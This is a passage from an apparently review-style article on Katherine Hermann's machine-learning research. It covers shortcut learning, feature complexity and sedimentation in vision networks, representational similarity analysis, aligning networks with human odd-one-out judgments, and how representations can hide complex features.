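In this formula, π_k is the cluster's share of the data, ‖μ_k‖ is its centre's distance from zero, and V is the average variance within clusters. If V is zero, π_k cancels out and large clusters have no advantage. If V and ‖μ_k‖ are both 1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31, and one with 5% gets 0.05. So a linear network can learn shortcuts too, and removing the nonlinear units would not prevent shortcut learning. This doesn't directly contradict the theorem, because Lim and colleagues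 changed how common the shortcut was, while Hermann and colleagues changed its amplification.

Lim and colleagues also extended the idea of availability to real datasets by measuring how well a set of labels aligns with the directions a network learns fastest. In Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs, the shortcut labels had higher availability than the correct labels. But the researchers chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so the comparison partly confirms what they had already seen.

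A fixed kernel also cannot describe how a network's features change during training. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) model that change as a competition between examples that strengthen different parts of the network. They conclude that training on the whole dataset at every step favours shortcuts, whereas training on small random batches favours core features. In an experiment with coloured digits, a network learned the colour before the digit. Smaller batches reduced the shortcut bias, and noise in the images increased it. Their proof assumes that separate subnetworks for the core and shortcut features already exist. Their analysis could still help explain Hermann and Lampinen's result with the 80% feature, because that network was trained on the whole dataset at each step. Small batches do not eliminate the bias,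 however, since Hermann and colleagues found a clear bias with batches of 64.

The activation function, the formula that determines each unit's output, also affects which features a network relies on. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes a search for new activation functions using images that combine a handwritten digit with a small photograph. Ordinary ReLU networks were prone to shortcuts. Learned activation functions could steer a network towards either the digit or the photograph, but they did not completely remove shortcut learning. A bias towards available features is common in nonlinear networks, but its strength and even its direction depend on design choices.

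### Simple and complex features in a network trained on photographs

In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024), Fel, Béthune and colleagues, with Hermann as last author, looked for similar preferences in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. An algorithm broke down the activity in the network's penultimate layer into 10,000 recurring patterns, about five for every unit in the layer. They treated each pattern as a feature and tested how early in the network a linear classifier, or probe, could recover it. Its complexity, K, is:

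K = 1 − (1/n) Σ I_ℓ

I_ℓ measures how well the probe recovers the feature from layer ℓ, and n is the number of layers. In practice, K ranges from about 0, for a feature that is easy to read from every layer, to about 1, for one that is hard to read until the end. Simple features included sky, sea, lines and watermarks, while the most complex included whiskers and insect legs. Simple features mostly passed from early layers to the end through residual connections, which carry a layer's output forward unchanged. The network built complex features gradually over many layers.

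Complex features also tended to appear later in training. The correlation between complexity and time of appearance was close to 0.5, so complexity accounts for about a quarter of the variation in timing. Fel and colleagues measured a feature's importance by its average contribution to the network's score for a class. After one pass through the training data, importance was largely unrelated to complexity. By the end of training, after 90 passes, simple features contributed more to decisions. Complex features still mattered as a group, since accuracy fell noticeably as the researchers removed more of them.

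This fits the synthetic results but cannot separate availability from predictivity. A feature such as sky may matter more because it is easy to extract, predicts the label well, or appears in many photographs. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that their measure gives frequent features higher importance.

Their most surprising result is that the average complexity of the top 1% of features by importance fell during training, while the overall average rose and then levelled off. They compare this to sedimentation, with the network gradually moving its most important features into earlier layers. The fall could have other explanations. They extracted a new set of features at each stage, so simpler features may have replaced complex ones at the top of the ranking. The complexity measure also assumes that each layer makes features as easy as possible for a linear probe to read, which they note is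 clearly untrue early in training.

In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) addressed the first of these problems by tracking individual features, which they matched across layers and stages of training by the images that activated them. Features moved towards earlier layers more often than towards deeper ones, mostly early in training. This supports the idea of sedimentation in a different architecture, although Järve and colleagues did not test whether the features that moved were the important ones.

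## Comparing representations in humans and machines

Fel and colleagues examined the internal workings of one network. It is harder to find out whether a network represents pictures as people do, because no unit in a ResNet corresponds to a particular cell in a brain. Researchers call this kind of agreement representational alignment. It differs from "alignment" in AI safety, which usually means making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. A network could group animals and tools exactly as people do and still pursue an unintended goal.

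The best-known method of comparison is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which checks whether two systems treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Suppose the inputs are photographs of an ordinary cat, a hairless cat and a fur coat. The table gives a person's and two networks' similarity scores for each pair, all of them invented.

| Pair | Person | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
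| Cat and hairless cat | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Cat and fur coat | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Hairless cat and fur coat | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

RSA correlates one column with another, often using a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the pairs. Network A has the pairs in the same order as the person, so it scores 1 even though its numbers are different. Network B, which relies on fur, has the top two pairs reversed and scores 0.5. A real study needs many more images, because three pairs would match the person's order by chance one time in six.

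RSA reduces each system to a table of how similarly it represents each pair of items, so it can compare systems even when the original measurements are of different kinds. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a 2008 study that showed the same pictures to monkeys and people. The study recorded the monkeys' brain activity with electrodes and the people's with a scanner, and used RSA to show that a high-level visual area represented the pictures similarly in both species.

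### Measuring, bridging and increasing alignment

*Getting Aligned* is a survey by Hermann and 32 others. It came out as a preprint in 2023, and ML Anthology lists it as published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. The long middle part of the author list is alphabetical, so Hermann's position does not indicate how much Hermann contributed.

"Getting aligned on representational alignment" argues that cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers keep rediscovering one another's ideas under different names. It therefore proposes a common way to describe comparisons, with five parts: the data, the two systems, the measurements from each, an optional step that converts them into a comparable form, and a function that produces a single score. In the monkey study, the conversion step produces the table of pairs and the function is the rank correlation.

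They sort research by its aim. Some studies only measure alignment, as the monkey study did. Others bridge two systems by translating their representations into a shared space. One team mapped different people's brain scans onto the activity of a CNN, which let it average responses from brains that differ in shape. A third group tries to increase alignment by changing at least one of the systems, as when engineers train a small network to imitate a large one.

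Networks more closely aligned with humans do not always perform better. Muttenthaler and colleagues' survey cites evidence that networks better at recognizing objects often match human similarity judgments less well. It also cites a U-shaped result, in which networks very similar to people or very different from them learned new tasks from fewer examples than networks in between. The choice of images can also distort a comparison, since ordinary photographs can hide whether a network relies on shape or texture.

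Similar representations do not guarantee similar behaviour, and systems with different representations can behave identically, just as two sorting algorithms can produce the same list. The survey raises the possibility that human-like representations could help give AI systems human values. Its example is a method that finds and adjusts directions in a model's activity related to honesty. This is weak support, because the method does not require the model to represent anything as a person would. The survey also warns that people may find it harder to tell a model's output from a person's, and that someone has to decide which people a system should resemble.

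### Adjusting a network with odd-one-out choices

With four colleagues, Hermann, Lampinen and Kornblith also co-wrote *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt et al., 2023), which tried to increase alignment and make networks more useful in the process. Ordinary training rewards a network for telling tabby cats from other classes, but does not directly reward it for placing tabbies closer to other cats than to raccoons. The researchers tried to supply this broader arrangement from human similarity judgments.

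They used 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people about photographs of 1,854 objects. Each question showed three pictures and asked for the odd one out. Someone who picks the hammer from a hammer, a cat and a dog has in effect chosen the cat and the dog as the closest pair. The researchers left the networks unchanged and learned a linear transformation of their representations, x′ = Wx + b, that would predict these choices. If S_ij is the similarity of pictures i and j after the transformation, the predicted probability that people will choose k as the odd one out is:

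p = exp(S_ij) ÷ (exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk))

If the three similarities are 2, 1 and 0, for example, there is a 67% chance that people leave the most similar pair together.

The researchers fitted their first version, the "naive transform", only to the human choices, with a standard penalty on large weights. It destroyed much of the fine detail in the representations. Only 12.2% of ImageNet test photographs kept the same nearest neighbour, out of 49,999 others, after the transformation. This happened because three objects chosen at random rarely include two breeds of dog, so people's answers mostly reflect broad categories, and a transformation can fit those answers without keeping the breeds apart.

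The second version, gLocal (for global and local), minimizes a sum of three terms:

(1 − α) × error on human choices + α × change in local structure + λ × ‖W − cI‖²

The second term compares each picture's similarities to all the others before and after the transformation, giving most weight to the most similar pictures. The third pulls W towards cI, a matrix that rescales every representation equally and so keeps their relative positions the same. The constants α and λ set the balance between the terms. With gLocal, 76.3% of photographs kept their nearest neighbour. A version without the second term still reached 73.7%, so most of this came from the third.

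Muttenthaler and colleagues then tested whether the new arrangement was useful. In few-shot learning, a simple classifier had to learn each category from five labelled examples. In anomaly detection, the system was given pictures of one class, such as cats, and had to flag anything else. The anomaly detection score is the probability that the system rates a random anomaly as more unusual than a random normal picture, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows the results for a large version of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with their captions.

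| CLIP ViT-L/14, original training data | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people's odd-one-out choices | 46.71% | 60.13% | 60.05% |
| Few-shot accuracy, average | 67.71% | 47.62% | 69.91% |
| Anomaly detection, average | 90.16% | 92.79% | 95.19% |

Preserving local structure barely reduced agreement with people, and few-shot learning depended on it. The naive transform lowered few-shot accuracy by 20 points, while gLocal raised it by about 2. Anomaly detection was less sensitive to the loss of local structure. The naive transform improved detection for this model and for one of the two other CLIP models with reported averages, although gLocal did better for all three.

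The gains were largest when the test involved unfamiliar members of a broad category. In one anomaly test, the system was shown three kinds of object from a category and had to accept two other kinds as normal. Its score rose from 73.7% to 87.1%. People devised the categories in such tests, so the scores partly measure agreement with people. Results on finer distinctions were mixed. Two CLIP models trained on other data became slightly worse at few-shot classification of textures and of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures.

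As a control, the researchers fitted gLocal to deliberately wrong odd-one-out choices. This either changed nothing or made performance much worse, so the benefit came from the content of the human answers. However, networks trained only on ImageNet showed no consistent improvement. The researchers suspect that the transformation can bring out human concepts only if a network already represents them, and that ImageNet networks may not.

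### The Re-Align workshop

Hermann organized the first Re-Align workshop with Ilia Sucholutsky, Lukas Muttenthaler, Erin Grant and Jascha Achterberg. It took place in Vienna on May 11, 2024, at the machine-learning conference ICLR. Like the survey, it was meant to give the three fields a shared framework. The invited speakers were Lampinen, Kornblith, SueYeon Chung of New York University, Bradley Love of University College London and Mariya Toneva of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems. Love also moderated a panel on how and why to measure alignment, according to ICLR's *Morning Panel* (2024).

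ICLR's *First Workshop on Representational Alignment (Re-Align)* lists more than thirty contributions, including a sceptical one by Marin Dujmović, Jeffrey Bowers and two colleagues on the problems of using RSA to infer that networks resemble brains. Bowers had led the critique of deep networks that Hermann answered in 2023. Re-Align later announced that the organizers had added insights from the workshop to the survey and that session recordings were available.

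One question on the programme was how representational alignment relates to alignment in the AI-safety sense. Hermann has made no known public statement on AI safety, risk or governance.

Hermann is not listed as an organizer of ICLR's *Second Workshop on Representational Alignment (Re²-Align)*, held in 2025, or of Re-Align (2026). The 2026 workshop shifted its focus from how to measure alignment to how to use it, such as to steer a model's behaviour.

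### When a representation hides a feature

RSA works best if the features that matter most to a system also cause the largest differences in its representations. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann built networks to test this. They trained an MLP on strings of 32 binary digits, as in Hermann and Lampinen's 2020 experiments, but with a separate output for each of two features. The easy feature was the value of a single digit, and the hard one was whether four other digits contained an odd number of ones. The trained network computed both features perfectly on new strings.

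The researchers then predicted the activity of the last hidden layer from each feature alone and calculated how much of the variation it explained:

variance explained = 1 − (variation left over ÷ total variation)

In July 2025, Lampinen and colleagues returned to the example and reported that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. The network needs just one linear step to get from that layer to either answer, so the two features have the same role there despite the tenfold gap.

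The 5% does control the hard answer. When the researchers shifted the layer's activity along the direction associated with the hard feature, they reversed every hard answer without changing the easy ones. This took a smaller shift than reversing the easy answers did. But someone who did not already know about the hard feature could easily miss it, because researchers often simplify a representation by keeping only its principal components, the directions in which activity varies most. With two components, the network still got every easy answer right but did no better than chance on the hard ones. Beating chance on those took at least four components.

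Part of the gap arises because networks learn the easy feature first, and features learned early tend to take up more of the representation. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The rest arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. To determine whether exactly one of X and Y is true, it can check for "X or Y, but not both" or for "X without Y, or Y without X". These methods produce different intermediate patterns, which spread the variation over more directions. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis and counted every pattern of the four relevant digits. A large gap remained in networks that had learned both features together, but it disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first.

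Features present in 10% of the examples also explained less variation than equally difficult ones present in half of them. In transformers, features that came earlier in the model's output generally explained more. One exception was that ResNets trained to report an object's colour, shape and texture represented shape most strongly, although they learned colour fastest and shape slowest. When the pictures contained three objects and the task was different, the same type of network represented colour and texture most strongly. Because these factors interact, there is no simple way to correct an RSA score for the bias. The experiments used small networks and artificial data, though Fel and colleagues found a compatible pattern in a network trained on photographs.

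### Consequences for comparing brains and networks

These biases can make RSA misleading about which networks are alike. Under RSA, a network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. Networks trained on the same hard tasks could even look less similar to one another than to networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs. The results were much the same when the researchers used cosine distance, which is less obviously sensitive to variation than their original measure.

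If brains have similar biases, which is unknown, a network could match most of the variation in brain activity by sharing only the simplest features. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that something like this might explain why very different AI models match brain activity about equally well. They also question a common benchmark, which judges a model by whether it predicts one person's brain activity as well as another person's brain does. Two people may compute the same complex feature in incompatible ways. Their brains would then predict each other poorly on that feature, and a model could reach the benchmark without computing it.

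Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption as an extreme case. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. Each step produces an encrypted result that would decrypt to the result of the same step in the ordinary calculation, so the computation is perfectly systematic even though the representations are designed to be unreadable. The example proves that a system can use a feature without representing it in any form that a researcher could easily decode, but it does not make this likely in a brain or an ordinary network. Computing this way is generally too slow for practical use, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the need for efficiency may push real systems towards simpler formats.

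Lampinen, Chan and Hermann do not conclude that researchers should give up on representations. The prominent easy feature did affect the network's behaviour, and the network that computed both features resembled the easy-only network because both computed the easy feature. A feature's prominence can also affect what a system learns next. When they trained new classifiers on top of an existing network's representations, the classifiers relied more on an easy feature than a hard one, even though both were equally and highly predictive of the new label. Analysing representations can therefore establish that a feature is present and important, but it is much worse at showing that no other important feature exists.

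A better similarity measure would probably not solve this. Giving every direction equal weight would mostly add noise, because all but two dimensions of the simple network's last hidden layer are irrelevant to its answers. Intervening on a representation gives stronger evidence, but researchers usually use the same biased analyses to choose where to intervene. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible across varied situations and then checking which representations cause it. In the simple network, this would quickly show that the prominent feature could not account for half of the answers. It would be far harder with a brain, because nobody can list all of its behaviour.

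This problem is only a small concern for the gains from odd-one-out choices, because Muttenthaler and colleagues also measured performance on separate tasks. It is a bigger concern for their RSA scores. For the large CLIP model, gLocal raised the correlation with human judgments on three other datasets from 0.26–0.36 to 0.64–0.73. This is good evidence that the model's broad categories became more like people's, but not that the model and people form them in the same way.
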